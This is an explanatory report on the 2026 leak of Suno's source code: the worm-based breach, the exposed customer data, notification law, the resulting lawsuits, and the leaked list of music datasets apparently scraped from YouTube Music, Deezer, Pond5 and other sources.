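# The July 2026 Suno leak: training data taken from YouTube Music, Deezer and other services

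## Suno and what was known about its training data before July 2026

Suno is a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose AI system generates songs from written prompts. On 15 July 2026 the news site 404 Media published *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, an account of source code that a hacker had taken from the company. The code appears to date from 2023 and 2024. It contains instructions for collecting music from other companies' services and notes on how much Suno had collected. According to 404 Media, the services included YouTube Music (2,013,545 clips at one count), Deezer, the lyrics site Genius and several stock music libraries. The breach of Suno's systems came eight months before the article. In a statement published in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*, a spokesperson said the company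 had identified a "limited security incident" in November 2025.

### The company

Suno's four founders had worked together at Kensho Technologies, where their projects included speech recognition for finance. Their first big product was Bark, a free text-to-speech model. Users soon began making music with it, according to *Making Transformers Sing*, Latent Space's early 2024 interview with Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman. Suno released a test version of its song generator on the chat platform Discord in July 2023 and later launched a website. In December 2023, it announced that Microsoft would build the generator into its Copilot chatbot.

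A user types a description, with or without lyrics, and within seconds the website returns two audio files. Free users can make ten files a day. The paid plans allow 500 files a month for $8 and 2,000 for $24, figures that Suno (2026) confirmed in a court filing of 1 September.

MusicRadar's *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries* reports over two million paid subscribers. Lazarus (2026), in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music*, reports 100 million lifetime users, $300 million in annual recurring revenue and seven million new tracks a day. In the September filing, Suno admitted only that "over 12,000,000 users" had generated music. That figure is probably a minimum, because a defendant answering a complaint responds to the number the plaintiff alleged.

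Shulman (2026) announced in *The Next Chapter for Suno* on 3 June that Suno had raised over $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, including the new money. Two years earlier, the record companies suing Suno had put its value at about $500 million.

### How a song generator learns

A digital recording is a list of numbers that give the height of the sound wave, measured tens of thousands of times a second. Shulman gives the rate as 48,000 in *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a May 2026 interview from Sequoia Capital. At that rate, a three-minute song contains more than eight million numbers per channel, and predicting them one by one takes a lot of computation. Developers therefore first train a codec, a network that compresses the wave into a much shorter sequence and can turn that sequence back into sound.

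*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) works through the token count for MusicGen, an open model from Meta. Its codec divides each second of audio into 50 frames and describes each frame with four tokens. A token is the number of an entry in a table of 2,048 entries. The first token identifies the entry closest to the frame, and each later token identifies the entry that best corrects the remaining error. That comes to 200 tokens a second, or 36,000 for a three-minute song.

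Developers then attach text to each recording: its lyrics, if it has any, and some description of genre, mood, tempo or type of voice. The model processes the tokens in order. At each position, it takes the text and all the earlier tokens as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal settings so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. If c is the text and u₁, u₂, … are the tokens, training reduces the sum of −log p(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁, c) over the whole recording. After training on enough recordings, the model can generate a song from text alone by drawing one token at a time and appending each to the sequence before drawing the next.

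In 2024, Shulman described Suno's approach this way: "Let me predict the next tiny little bit of audio." He explained in the 2026 interview that, for a prompt such as "upbeat '90s hip-hop track about a road trip", a separate language model writes the lyrics and the system expands the rest into a fuller set of style cues. The music model then generates audio from both.

Suno has not published its full design. Shulman told Latent Space that turning audio into tokens was the biggest part of the company's "secret sauce" and said only that the method resembled open-source ones. MusicGen's numbers therefore illustrate the technique, but Suno's could differ a good deal.

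Suno builds almost no musical knowledge into its model. It doesn't supply a list of notes or instruments because, in Shulman's view, any such list would limit what the model could produce. The model must therefore learn what a sitar or a gospel choir sounds like from recordings, and covering every genre takes a lot of them. *Towards Unified Song Generation and Singing Voice Conversion with Accompaniment Co-Generation* (2026) reports collecting 30,000 hours of songs, and *LaDA-Band* (2026), which describes a system that writes accompaniments for a given voice, reports about 100,000. Suno has spoken of "tens of millions" of recordings. Even ten million, at three minutes each, would total half a million hours.

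Shulman has since told Sequoia Capital that "music is really not a scale problem," crediting research and data on which songs users prefer. He had been asked about both data and computing power, but his reasons mostly concerned model size, so they do not show that Suno could have started with a small collection of music.

Instruments cover part of the singing in a finished mix, which makes it harder for a model to learn how written words correspond to sung sounds. *Towards Unified Song Generation and Singing Voice Conversion with Accompaniment Co-Generation* uses software to separate the vocals from the accompaniment, then transcribes them with two speech-recognition models. Shulman said in 2024 that vocals were a particular weakness for Suno and that the company also trained on audio other than music, suggesting that other kinds of human voice could help. This may explain the podcasts in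 the company's files.

A music model learns to follow prompts from recordings paired with descriptions. A request for early 1980s synth-pop works only if the model was trained on recordings described in similar words. Such pairs are scarce, as Modrzejewski and colleagues note, and many developers use language models to write the missing captions. Open collections are also noisy, so developers filter clips by sound quality or add a quality label to each one. A large, well-recorded catalogue that already has tags and lyrics saves much of this work, which gives developers a reason to look at streaming services and stock libraries.

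### What Suno had admitted

For its first year, Suno described its training data only vaguely. One co-founder wrote on Discord that it was a "mix of proprietary and public data". Insurance Journal (2024) reported that when Bloomberg asked in 2024, Suno and its rival Udio would not specify what they had used beyond publicly available data from the internet. In letters before the lawsuit, Suno called its training data "confidential business information".

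On 24 June 2024 record companies belonging to Universal Music Group, Sony Music Entertainment and Warner Music Group sued Suno in the federal court in Massachusetts. They had no access to the training data, so they based their argument on the songs Suno generated. UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024) describes prompting Suno with the lyrics of well-known hits and a description of the style. The labels got 29 outputs resembling Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", including one with the same melodic shape on "go Johnny, go, go". They said such close similarity was possible only if Suno had copied the originals. They also found outputs containing producer tags, the short spoken or sung signatures that some producers and artists put on their tracks, in one case when the prompt had not mentioned the producer.

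Suno (2024) replied on 1 August that the inference from "Johnny B. Goode" failed, because Spotify carries hundreds of recordings of that song and a model could have learned the tune from any of them. This is a fair point, but it works less well against the producer tags, which a cover version has little reason to reproduce. Suno also said that the lawsuit was no "whodunnit" and that the tens of millions of recordings behind its model "presumably included" some belonging to the labels. It described its training data as including "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" accessible on the open internet, together with text descriptions found in the same way. It said it had respected paywalls, passwords and similar barriers. Suno argued that this copying was fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying.

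It was therefore known from August 2024 that Suno had trained on commercial music without licences from the labels, but not where the files had come from. In its answer, the company did not name any service, say how much came from each source or describe how it collected the files. "Accessible on the open Internet" can cover both an MP3 that a musician offers for download and a song that YouTube streams to anyone but does not provide as a file. The remark about paywalls was also hard to test without a list of sources, and it drew more attention once Deezer and Pond5, which both charge for access, appeared in the leak.

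The labels knew more than the public did. In May 2025, Suno told them that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with free tools such as yt-dlp, which saves audio and video from websites. The judge recorded this in an August 2026 order, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. By May 2026, Universal and Sony had also searched the training data using audio fingerprinting, which matches recordings by a compact signature of their sound, and said they had found about 61,000 of their recordings there. Companies outside that case did not have this access to the data. Jamendo, a licensing platform in Luxembourg whose name also appears in the leaked code, still filed its own suit on 29 June, sixteen days before the leak.

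Warner was no longer a plaintiff by then, having settled with Suno in November 2025, the same month as the breach. The two companies entered a licensing partnership that lets users generate music with the voices, names and likenesses of Warner artists who agree to it. Suno also bought Songkick, Warner's concert-discovery app, and promised to retire its existing models once licensed ones arrived in 2026.

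### Timeline

- 24 June 2024: Universal, Sony and Warner labels sue Suno.
- 1 August 2024: Suno answers that it trained on "tens of millions of recordings".
- May 2025: Suno tells the labels that it downloaded audio from YouTube.
- September 2025: the labels accuse Suno of stream ripping, meaning the saving of streamed recordings as permanent files.
- November 2025: Suno identifies the breach. Warner settles.
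- May 2026: Universal and Sony ask to add some 61,000 recordings to the 560 in their suit.
- 15 July 2026: 404 Media publishes its report on the stolen code.
- 31 July 2026: the date to which a Munich court had put off its ruling in a suit by GEMA, the German music rights society. Suno disputes the judgment, as Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, notes.
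- 12 August 2026: Suno signs a licensing deal with the music company BMG.
- 18 August 2026: Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV allows the stream-ripping claim but refuses to add the extra recordings to the existing case.
- 1 September 2026: Suno formally admits that it obtained training data from YouTube using yt-dlp.
- 18 September 2026: Universal and Sony labels file a second suit, over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). They also target Suno's new v6 models, as Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, reports.
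- 30 October 2026: Suno asks the court to pause the second suit until it has decided the fair use question in the first, a motion that PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) covers.
- 8 November 2026: Chen (2026), in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*, reports new suits by owners of rights in the music of Elvis Presley and Eminem.
- 30 November 2026: Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, reports that The Chicks and 15 others have joined a class action by the songwriter Jason Isbell and others over AI copies of their voices and likenesses, and that the judge has declined to dismiss it.

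## How Suno was hacked, what was taken and how the company responded

The hacker who broke into Suno uses the name ellie.191. According to Music Business Worldwide, ellie.191 told 404 Media that they got in through a single Suno employee infected with Shai-Hulud, a worm that collects developers' login credentials. Those credentials gave access to Suno's source code and, the hacker said, its customer list and payment records. Suno has confirmed an intrusion in November 2025, but its published statements do not describe how the intruder got in, so the hacker is the only source for the method.

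### The worm

Companies build much of their software from free components written by others. Programmers who work in JavaScript, the main language of websites, get most of these components through npm. *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, 2025) describes npm as the default package manager for Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript. An attacker who slips harmful code into a popular package can reach every developer who then installs it, without breaking into any of their companies. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack.

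Shai-Hulud does this automatically. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches the machine for credentials and sends them out. If any of those credentials allow the developer to publish packages, the worm adds itself to those packages too, and their users become the next victims. The security news site Krebs on Security (2025) quotes the researcher Nicholas Weaver calling it "a supply chain attack that conducts a supply chain attack".

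The worm spread in two waves in 2025. Someone altered the first package on 14 September, and the security company Socket made the attack public the next day, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). By 23 September the worm had infected over 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. They included packages from the large security company CrowdStrike.

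A new version of the worm appeared on 24 November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week. Its lower-bound estimate was that the worm had taken data from over 500 users of the code-hosting site GitHub, in more than 150 organisations. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes another campaign in August 2026.

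The stolen credentials are mostly access tokens for GitHub and keys for the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A token works like a password that one program presents to another. Anyone with an employee's GitHub token can copy the private code it lets that employee read. A cloud key can give similar access to the servers a company rents, which often hold its databases. Because programs use these credentials with nobody present to enter a code from a phone, a stolen one often works without any further check. The damage depends on how many systems the credential can open and how soon the company cancels it.

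The hacker seems to have used one Suno employee's credentials to reach both old source code and tens of millions of customer records. This suggests the employee had broad access, though the hacker may have found keys to other systems in the source code, a common weakness, and used them to reach the customer records.

The hacker, ellie.191, may not have written the Shai-Hulud worm or aimed it at Suno. More likely, the worm reached the Suno employee by chance and ellie.191 used the credentials it had posted. Krebs on Security and Datadog Security Labs both describe Shai-Hulud posting stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories, where anyone could pick them up for a time. A worm that spreads through shared packages is also hard to aim at one person, although press accounts describe the hacker "hitting" or infecting an employee, which sounds deliberate. A chance infection would fit the hacker's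 claim to have had no particular motive, made when ellie.191 told 404 Media, "I like to hack anything and everything."

The dates suggest that the credential was stolen in the November wave. Have I Been Pwned's *Suno* (2026), an entry in a database that lets people check whether their email address is in a stolen dataset, puts the breach on 25 November 2025, one day after the new version of the worm appeared. The timing isn't proof, because a credential stolen in September could still have worked two months later if nobody had cancelled it. Suno says it identified the incident in November, which would be within five days if the breach date is right, but the hacker had already copied the data by then.

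### From the hacker to the public

The breach stayed out of the news for almost eight months, until the hacker gave 404 Media source code, information about Suno's training libraries and a sample of customer records. The reason for the delay is unclear. A ransom attempt could explain it, but CPO Magazine's *AI Music Generating Platform Suno Data Breach Affects over 55 Million People* notes that Suno has not disclosed receiving any demand.

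After the article of 15 July, the public learned about the source code mainly from what 404 Media quoted. On 20 July Have I Been Pwned announced that it had a copy of the customer data and had added the email addresses to its database, so people could search for their own. Have I Been Pwned's *Suno Data Breach* (2026) does not say where that copy came from. teiss' *Suno data breach exposed personal information of more than 55 million users* reports that the stolen data had "appeared online" before the first article. That would mean other people may have copies too, but the better-placed sources do not confirm it.

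There is good evidence that the source code is genuine. Suno described it in a statement as "outdated source code that is no longer in use at Suno", which implies that the company once used it. The code is also consistent with the admission about YouTube that Suno made to the labels six months before the breach.

Jamendo's lawsuit, filed before the leak, also supports the authenticity of the files. It alleges that Suno trained on a dataset of roughly 55,600 Jamendo tracks. The leaked files list 3,726 hours of audio under "jamendo", which is about four minutes a track if the two refer to the same collection. A forger who had read the complaint could have made up a matching figure, but the match and Suno's statement together make forgery very unlikely.

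Even genuine code can mislead, especially in extracts. 404 Media quoted comments and totals from the files, but an outside programmer would need much more to check how the system worked. A comment saying that a program will collect from a service does not prove that it finished the job, and a total for a dataset does not show which of Suno's models used it. Readers also cannot tell whether the hacker copied everything or only part. Suno's statement acknowledged the code in general terms but did not confirm any particular line or number.

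Some of the customers in the hacker's sample of customer records confirmed to 404 Media that they had signed up to Suno with their phone numbers, and said the company had never told them about a breach. CyberInsider's *Data breach at AI music service Suno exposed 55 million accounts* explains that Have I Been Pwned checks datasets before adding them. A listing there does not mean that the company has confirmed the breach.

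About 24% of the addresses had appeared in earlier breaches, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Five things to know about Suno’s data breach*, and some 42 million were new to the service. This is also evidence that the breach was real, because people who fake a breach often recycle old lists, in which most of the addresses are already in circulation.

### The customer data

404 Media first reported that the hacker had accessed information on "hundreds of thousands" of customers. Five days later, Have I Been Pwned counted 55,282,226 unique email addresses. The later figure is more reliable because it comes from a count of the dataset, while the earlier one came from the hacker's account. It remains unclear what the hacker meant by "hundreds of thousands." Suno spokesperson Rachel Racusen "did not dispute" the new total after TechCrunch reported it, according to Varvaris (2026), in *Suno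 Confirms Breach That Reportedly Impacted 55.3 Million Users*.

The count is of email addresses, so the number of people may be higher or lower. One person can open several accounts, and someone who signed up with only a phone number may have no email address in the data. Even so, the addresses probably represent a large share of everyone who had registered with Suno by late 2025. The count is more than four times the 12 million users that Suno admitted to in its September 2026 court filing, although that filing concerned people who had generated music, and some registered users never do.

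For most of these people, the data consisted of an email address, a phone number or both. A much smaller group had more exposed, because the dataset also contained tens of thousands of purchase records from Stripe, which processes Suno's payments. According to Have I Been Pwned, these records contained names, physical addresses, purchase amounts, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of payment cards.

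The hacker does not appear to have copied Suno's whole payment history, since even 100,000 purchase records, each from a different customer, would cover at most 5% of its paid subscribers. The description of the data also doesn't mention passwords. Have I Been Pwned advises users to change their passwords, but this looks like its standard advice. Many people log in to Suno through Google, Apple, Microsoft or Discord and so have no separate Suno password.

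CPO Magazine calls the stolen information "not particularly sensitive" but warns that it could be used for phishing, in which a criminal poses as a trusted company to get people to hand over something more valuable. An email is much more convincing if it mentions a real purchase, the correct amount and the last four digits of the card used.

Chimicles Schwartz Kriner & Donaldson-Smith's *Suno Data Breach Investigation* lists more dangers, including card fraud and SIM swapping, where a criminal persuades a phone company to transfer someone's number. The firm, which was looking for clients to sue Suno, assumed that the data included the same person's name, phone number, address and card details. That can be true only of people in the Stripe records. Everyone else will probably get more spam and phishing, which are easier to guard against if they know their address has leaked.

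### Suno's account of the breach

Suno gave its main statement to 404 Media in July 2026, and Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* (2026) quotes it at length. The company described the hack as "a limited security incident that was quickly contained". It said it had investigated immediately and "verified" that the incident primarily involved old source code and that "no sensitive personal information was compromised". It also said it had no access to customers' full card numbers in Stripe. Suno said it had decided individual notices "were not warranted under applicable privacy laws" because of the "limited nature of the customer information believed to be involved".

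The remark about card numbers agrees with what Have I Been Pwned found. "Limited" is harder to accept for a breach involving 55 million addresses, unless it refers to the kind of information rather than the number of people. The statement gave no number, so readers who saw it next to the figure of "hundreds of thousands" in the same article would have greatly underestimated the scale.

"Sensitive personal information" has a narrow legal meaning in some places. In California's consumer privacy act, the phrase covers data such as social security numbers, health data, precise location, and account logins or card numbers together with the codes needed to use them. It doesn't cover email addresses, phone numbers or home addresses. If Suno had that definition in mind, its claim may well be correct, but a customer whose name, home address and purchases were in the stolen data would probably have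 understood the phrase more broadly.

Suno later changed its wording. Responding to a lawsuit at the end of July, a spokesperson told Music Business Worldwide that the incident mainly involved old code, along with "a limited amount of information associated with certain users". In the quoted parts of the reply, Suno did not repeat the claim that nothing sensitive was taken. The company said it had hired an outside cybersecurity expert to audit its initial findings. Interspace Music's *Suno Faces Class Action Over 55.3 Million User Data Breach* adds that Suno promised to invest more in its security team.

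Seemant Sehgal, the founder of the security company BreachLock, told CPO Magazine that when the disclosed scope of a breach grows this quickly, either the first investigation was rushed or the company could not see enough of its own systems. This is not quite fair to Suno, because the low figure came from the hacker, and Suno may have known the true number since November. If so, the company called the incident limited even though it knew it had lost tens of millions of addresses.

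### Whether Suno had to tell its users

The US has no general federal law that would have required Suno to notify its customers, but all 50 states have notification laws, according to guidance from the law firm Ropes & Gray cited in Complete Music Update's *Two class action lawsuits filed over Suno’s big data breach* (2026). A company must usually notify people only if the breach exposed certain categories of information, such as social security numbers. This first test doesn't depend on how many people were affected, so a state law can require no notice even if ten million people's email addresses leaked.

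Based on the reported facts, California law probably did not require Suno to send breach notices. The state's breach law applies when someone's name leaks with certain other data, such as a social security or driving licence number, medical information, or a card number with any code needed to use it. It also applies when an email address or username leaks with a password or security answer that would open an online account. Suno's main dataset had email addresses but, as far as anyone has reported, no passwords. The Stripe records had names but only the last four digits of card numbers.

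Massachusetts, where Suno is based, has a shorter list that leaves out email addresses. It is stricter about cards, because a name and a card number are enough even without a security code. The statute doesn't mention partial numbers. Suno has the stronger argument that four digits and an expiry date don't count as a card number, since nobody can charge a card with its last four digits. The company's position is therefore sound in the two states that matter most here, if the published description of the data is complete.

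European law is less favourable to Suno. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including an ordinary email address, and applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A company must report a breach to a data protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must tell the people affected only if the risk to them is likely to be high. Britain has kept nearly identical rules.

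Suno could reasonably argue that a leaked email address does not create a high risk. The argument is weaker for customers in the Stripe records, whose names, home addresses and purchase details leaked. It would be weaker still as a reason for not telling the authorities, because Suno would have to show that a breach on this scale was unlikely to cause any risk. The number of Europeans in the dataset is not public. Suno's statement was about individual notices and did not make clear whether it had reported the breach to a regulator, which companies often do without publicity.

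Suno could have warned its users even if these laws did not require it. Complete Music Update reported that it had not formally done so as of 29 July, and later coverage does not mention a notice. Many users probably learned of the breach from the news or from Have I Been Pwned, eight months after it happened. Until then, they had no particular reason to be suspicious of an email about their Suno account.

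### Lawsuits and regulators

Two Suno users, Frank Rugnetta and Alec Pilavian, filed separate proposed class actions in Massachusetts in late July. Each wants to represent all affected users in the US. According to Complete Music Update, one complaint alleges that Suno stored its data in a "negligent and/or reckless manner" and that this kind of attack was a known risk. The claim that the risk was known has some support if the hacker did get in through the November wave, because the US government had by then been warning companies about Shai-Hulud for two months. Those warnings don't show what precautions Suno had taken.

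Pilavian, who lives in Florida, sued on 24 July, seeking damages and a court order for at least ten years of credit monitoring. Interspace Music reports that the suit seeks more than $5 million. That figure is the usual threshold for bringing a large class action in federal court, so it is a poor guide to what the plaintiffs might recover.

Both suits complain about Suno's silence, but Complete Music Update lists their claims as negligence, breach of an implied contract, breach of the duty of good faith, and unjust enrichment. None of these depends on the notification laws, so the court could decide both cases without ruling on whether Suno was right that notices were "not warranted".

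The plaintiffs will have to show that the breach harmed them. A Massachusetts appeals court recently rejected a claim from a man who described severe distress because criminals could see his private information. The court held that he had not alleged "any cognizable damage, such as monetary loss", as quoted in Constangy's *"Cognizable damage" required for data breach claims, MA appeals court says*. Constangy, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, welcomed the decision but acknowledges that lower courts in the state do not have to follow it. The complaints against Suno rely heavily on the risk of future fraud and the time users will spend protecting themselves, and both could face the same objection.

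Federal judges in Massachusetts have not always rejected these claims. The National Law Review describes a mixed ruling in a case against American International College, where hackers allegedly took the data of more than 11,000 current and former students. The issues included the economic loss doctrine, which generally bars negligence claims over purely financial harm. This is a problem for data breach plaintiffs because the doctrine may exclude their financial losses, and distress alone may not be enough to support a claim. It is one reason to add contract claims, as Rugnetta and Pilavian have done. Neither of their cases appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026.

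No regulator appears to have announced an inquiry into the breach either. Italy's competition authority opened an investigation of Suno in October, but into the company's terms of service. The News International's *Italy antitrust regulator opens investigation into AI music startup Suno* (2026) lists the authority's concerns, among them broad licences over what users make, price changes that Suno can impose on its own, and a clause that forces disputes into arbitration in the US. American companies often use such clauses to stop class actions, so Suno may yet invoke its own against Rugnetta and Pilavian.

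## What the leaked files say Suno collected

The stolen files include a list of nine datasets that Suno had built, with the length of each in hours. 404 Media found the list in the comments of one file. Comments are notes for programmers that the computer skips, so running the code would not confirm the totals. But the figures are given to the hour, which suggests that somebody measured existing collections, since targets would more likely be round numbers.

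| Suno's label | Hours | Share of total | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | 152,162 | 39.9% | YouTube Music, recordings with tags |
| youtube_music | 113,879 | 29.8% | YouTube Music, Google's music streaming service |
| pond5_music | 62,117 | 16.3% | Pond5, a stock library that sells music to video makers |
| imslp | 19,514 | 5.1% | International Music Score Library Project, a free library of mostly classical scores and recordings |
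| genius_hq | 17,615 | 4.6% | Lyrics from Genius; source of the audio unclear |
| deezer | 12,287 | 3.2% | Deezer, a French music streaming service |
| jamendo | 3,726 | 1.0% | Jamendo, a platform for independent musicians |
| freesound | 410 | 0.1% | Freesound, a collection of sounds that users upload |
| musescore_lyrics | 103 | under 0.1% | Probably MuseScore, a sheet music program and website |
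| Total | 381,813 | 100% | |

The total is about 43.6 years of continuous audio, nearly four times the 100,000 hours used to train LaDA-Band, the academic system that generates accompaniments. Suno could probably have trained a capable song generator on these nine datasets alone.

### The sources

The two largest datasets appear to come from YouTube Music. Together they hold 266,041 hours, about 70% of the total. "Ytm" is a natural abbreviation for the service, and RouteNote's *Suno hack reveals AI music training data scraped from YouTube* reads ytm_tagged as "tagged YouTube audio", which is a sensible interpretation of the name. The published extracts do not show what the tags were or who wrote them.

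Pond5, which belongs to Shutterstock, advertises 2.5 million music tracks. According to Music Business Worldwide, 404 Media concluded that Suno had taken a substantial portion of them. The 62,117 hours would amount to about 1.1 million tracks if they averaged three minutes and 24 seconds, about 1.9 million if they averaged two minutes, and the entire catalogue if they averaged 89 seconds. Stock libraries sell many short pieces for advertisements and videos, so Suno may have had anything from under half of Pond5's music to nearly all of it. Sellers also add keywords to the tracks so that buyers can find them.

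The International Music Score Library Project (IMSLP) mainly offers scores whose copyright has expired, but it also hosts recordings. The 19,514 hours from IMSLP are probably the least contentious of the large datasets. They may still be under copyright, because a performer or record company can own rights in a recording even when the work itself, such as a Beethoven sonata, is free for anyone to record.

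Genius publishes lyrics and hosts no songs, so the 17,615 hours of audio in genius_hq must have come from somewhere else. MusicRadar points out that Apple Music subscribers can play songs through Genius, so Suno may have collected the audio that way. Or it may have started with the lyrics and looked for matching recordings on other services, which would have helped with vocals, Suno's weak point. "Hq" presumably means high quality, though it could refer to the lyrics or to the sound. If the audio came from YouTube, YouTube's share of the whole list would rise from 70% to 74%.

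The Jamendo music Suno collected may well be a known research dataset. Around 2019, Jamendo selected a small part of its catalogue for the Music Technology Group (MTG) at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Researchers use the selection to develop programs that label music automatically, and its 195 tags cover genre, instrument and mood. MTG lists 55,701 tracks longer than 30 seconds, which matches the leaked total if tracks average about four minutes. Jamendo's *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) puts the full catalogue at more than 500,000 tracks by over 40,000 artists. At the same average length, that would be more than 33,000 hours, about nine times what Suno had. The research dataset therefore fits much better than a copy of the whole site, although another selection of similar size would give the same total.

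Freesound, run by the same Barcelona group, consists largely of sound effects, field recordings and short musical samples, though 404 Media classes it with stock music libraries. It contributed very little, just 410 hours.

The smallest dataset, musescore_lyrics, is 103 hours long, so it must contain audio of some kind, although its name suggests only scores and lyrics. MuseScore is a free program for writing sheet music, with a website where people share their scores. The dataset may pair sung or synthesised performances with scores that show which syllable falls on which note, which would be useful for teaching a model to sing words at the right time. This is a guess from the name, but the dataset is so small that a wrong guess would matter little.

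### From hours to songs

A separate file, named youtube_music, gives a count of 2,013,545 "music clips" as of its last update, the figure that most news reports led with. Suno's files do not define a clip. It could be a whole song or an excerpt, which affects any estimate of how many works Suno copied.

The hours offer a way to check:

113,879 hours × 3,600 ÷ 2,013,545 clips ≈ 204 seconds per clip

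That is three minutes and 24 seconds, about the length of an ordinary pop song, so a clip is probably a complete track. The calculation assumes that both figures describe the same collection at about the same time. *Suno Hack Reveals Platform Reportedly Scraped 'Decades' Worth Of Music* (Jenke, 2026) presents them that way, but they come from different files. If the collection had doubled between the clip count and the later hour count, the true average would be 102 seconds. A large mismatch is unlikely because the result is a plausible song length, but it is still possible.

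If tracks average 204 seconds, ytm_tagged would hold about 2.7 million recordings, genius_hq about 311,000, and Deezer's 12,287 hours about 217,000. But Deezer also offers free 30-second previews, and if Suno collected those, the same hours would hold about 1.47 million. The extracts that 404 Media published do not show whether Suno collected full songs or previews. Suno has said that it respected paywalls, which is easier to reconcile with collecting free previews than with collecting full songs from a subscription service.

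Headlines such as Mixmag's *AI music generator Suno scraped "millions of songs" from YouTube and Deezer* are accurate for the two services combined, but nearly all of those songs came from YouTube. The Deezer audio is too short to contain millions of songs, since even one million would have to average 44 seconds each.

These estimates count some recordings more than once. The tagged YouTube dataset may include much of the untagged one, and the same hit song may be in the YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius collections. Popular recordings also reappear on compilations and deluxe editions within a single service. The real overlap is unknown, but if every recording in youtube_music were also in ytm_tagged, removing those duplicates would leave 267,934 hours, or about 30.6 years. YouTube's share would fall to 57%, and Deezer's would rise to 4.6%.

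### How much of the training data the list covers

The leaked list falls well short of the "tens of millions of recordings" that Suno admitted to in 2024. It totals 381,813 hours, or about 6.7 million recordings if they average 204 seconds each, and fewer if the datasets overlap. For the list to contain 20 million recordings, their average length would have to be only 69 seconds.

The numbers would be consistent if Suno was counting pieces of songs. Developers often cut audio into short segments before training, and 381,813 hours would make about 46 million 30-second segments. Suno's own wording makes this less likely. Music In Africa's *US judge reopens debate over Udio AI training data* quotes an earlier Suno description of "tens of millions of public music audio files", which sounds like a count of separate songs. But a programmer could save each segment as a file, so the phrase does not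 rule out segments.

The list is probably incomplete. The comments appear to date from 2023 or 2024, and Suno may have kept collecting after that. It may also have had datasets that this file doesn't mention. For example, the published list has no entry for podcasts, although other code shows that Suno sought about a million hours of them.

Jenke describes an investigation in which Alex Reisner, a reporter at *The Atlantic*, found four song datasets that AI developers were sharing. One had 12 million songs, nearly twice the estimated number of items in Suno's whole list. Jenke doesn't say that Suno used any of the four, but their existence shows that a developer could obtain millions of songs without collecting each one from a streaming service.

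The exact size of Suno's training data would show how much is missing, but in May 2026 the company asked the court to seal the total number of audio files that Universal and Sony alleged it had used. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno moves to keep size of its AI training data sealed* quotes a declaration by Georg Kucsko, Suno's chief technology officer, who said competitors could use the number to "benchmark their own systems" against Suno's. The labels replied that Suno had already admitted to tens of millions of recordings, so a more precise count would reveal little, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony urge court to reject Suno's bid*. The labels' argument is stronger when it comes to copying Suno's method, because knowing how many songs a rival used is much less helpful than knowing which ones it chose and how it described them.

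Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, a notice for California consumers, now gives a larger total of "over 100 million music audio files", but this doesn't fill the gap. The notice describes models trained on users' content and licensed music, so most of those files may be songs that people generated with Suno or uploaded to it.

### Collecting audio and training on it

To prove that Suno trained its released models on music from every service in the list, the leak would need to include evidence that Suno collected the audio, organised it into a dataset and used that dataset to train a model it released. Many reports treated the leak as such proof. However, developers routinely discard some of the material they collect because it is noisy, duplicated or legally risky, and they also train experimental models that they never release.

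The list is good evidence for the first two claims for all nine datasets, except that the recordings in genius_hq probably did not come from Genius itself. It gives measured totals for datasets that 404 Media says Suno "had created". The published extracts contain less about what happened next.

The most useful clue is a comment in another file that lists the sources a program would use: "genius_hq, youtube_music, freesound, jamendo, imp, deezer, ytm_tagged". "Imp" is presumably IMSLP. Several of these are names of Suno's own datasets, so the program was probably combining collections the company already had. According to the comment, "non-music will be filtered out", which makes sense when preparing data for a music model and would remove much of Freesound. This suggests that the material was meant for training, though someone at Suno may have changed the selection later.

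Pond5 and MuseScore are missing from that comment. The omission hardly matters for MuseScore, but Pond5 was the third-largest dataset. Suno may have acquired that dataset after somebody wrote the comment, or kept it for another purpose. So the evidence that Suno trained on Pond5 is somewhat weaker than the dataset's size suggests.

The evidence from outside the leak is much stronger for YouTube. In its September 2026 answer to the labels, Suno admitted that it had obtained YouTube audio "for use as training data". This wording explains why Suno downloaded the audio, but doesn't establish that every file was used to train a model. Suno also said that it built its model by showing it "tens of millions" of recordings from publicly available sources, and YouTube is the only source it named.

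The labels' search of the training data also points to YouTube. They say the data contained "millions" of their recordings. Only the YouTube datasets in the leaked list are large enough to hold that many. Deezer and genius_hq together would hold about 528,000 full songs, or around 1.8 million items if the Deezer files were previews. The other sources mostly carry stock, classical or independent music. If the labels are right, most of their recordings probably came from YouTube or from a source not in the list.

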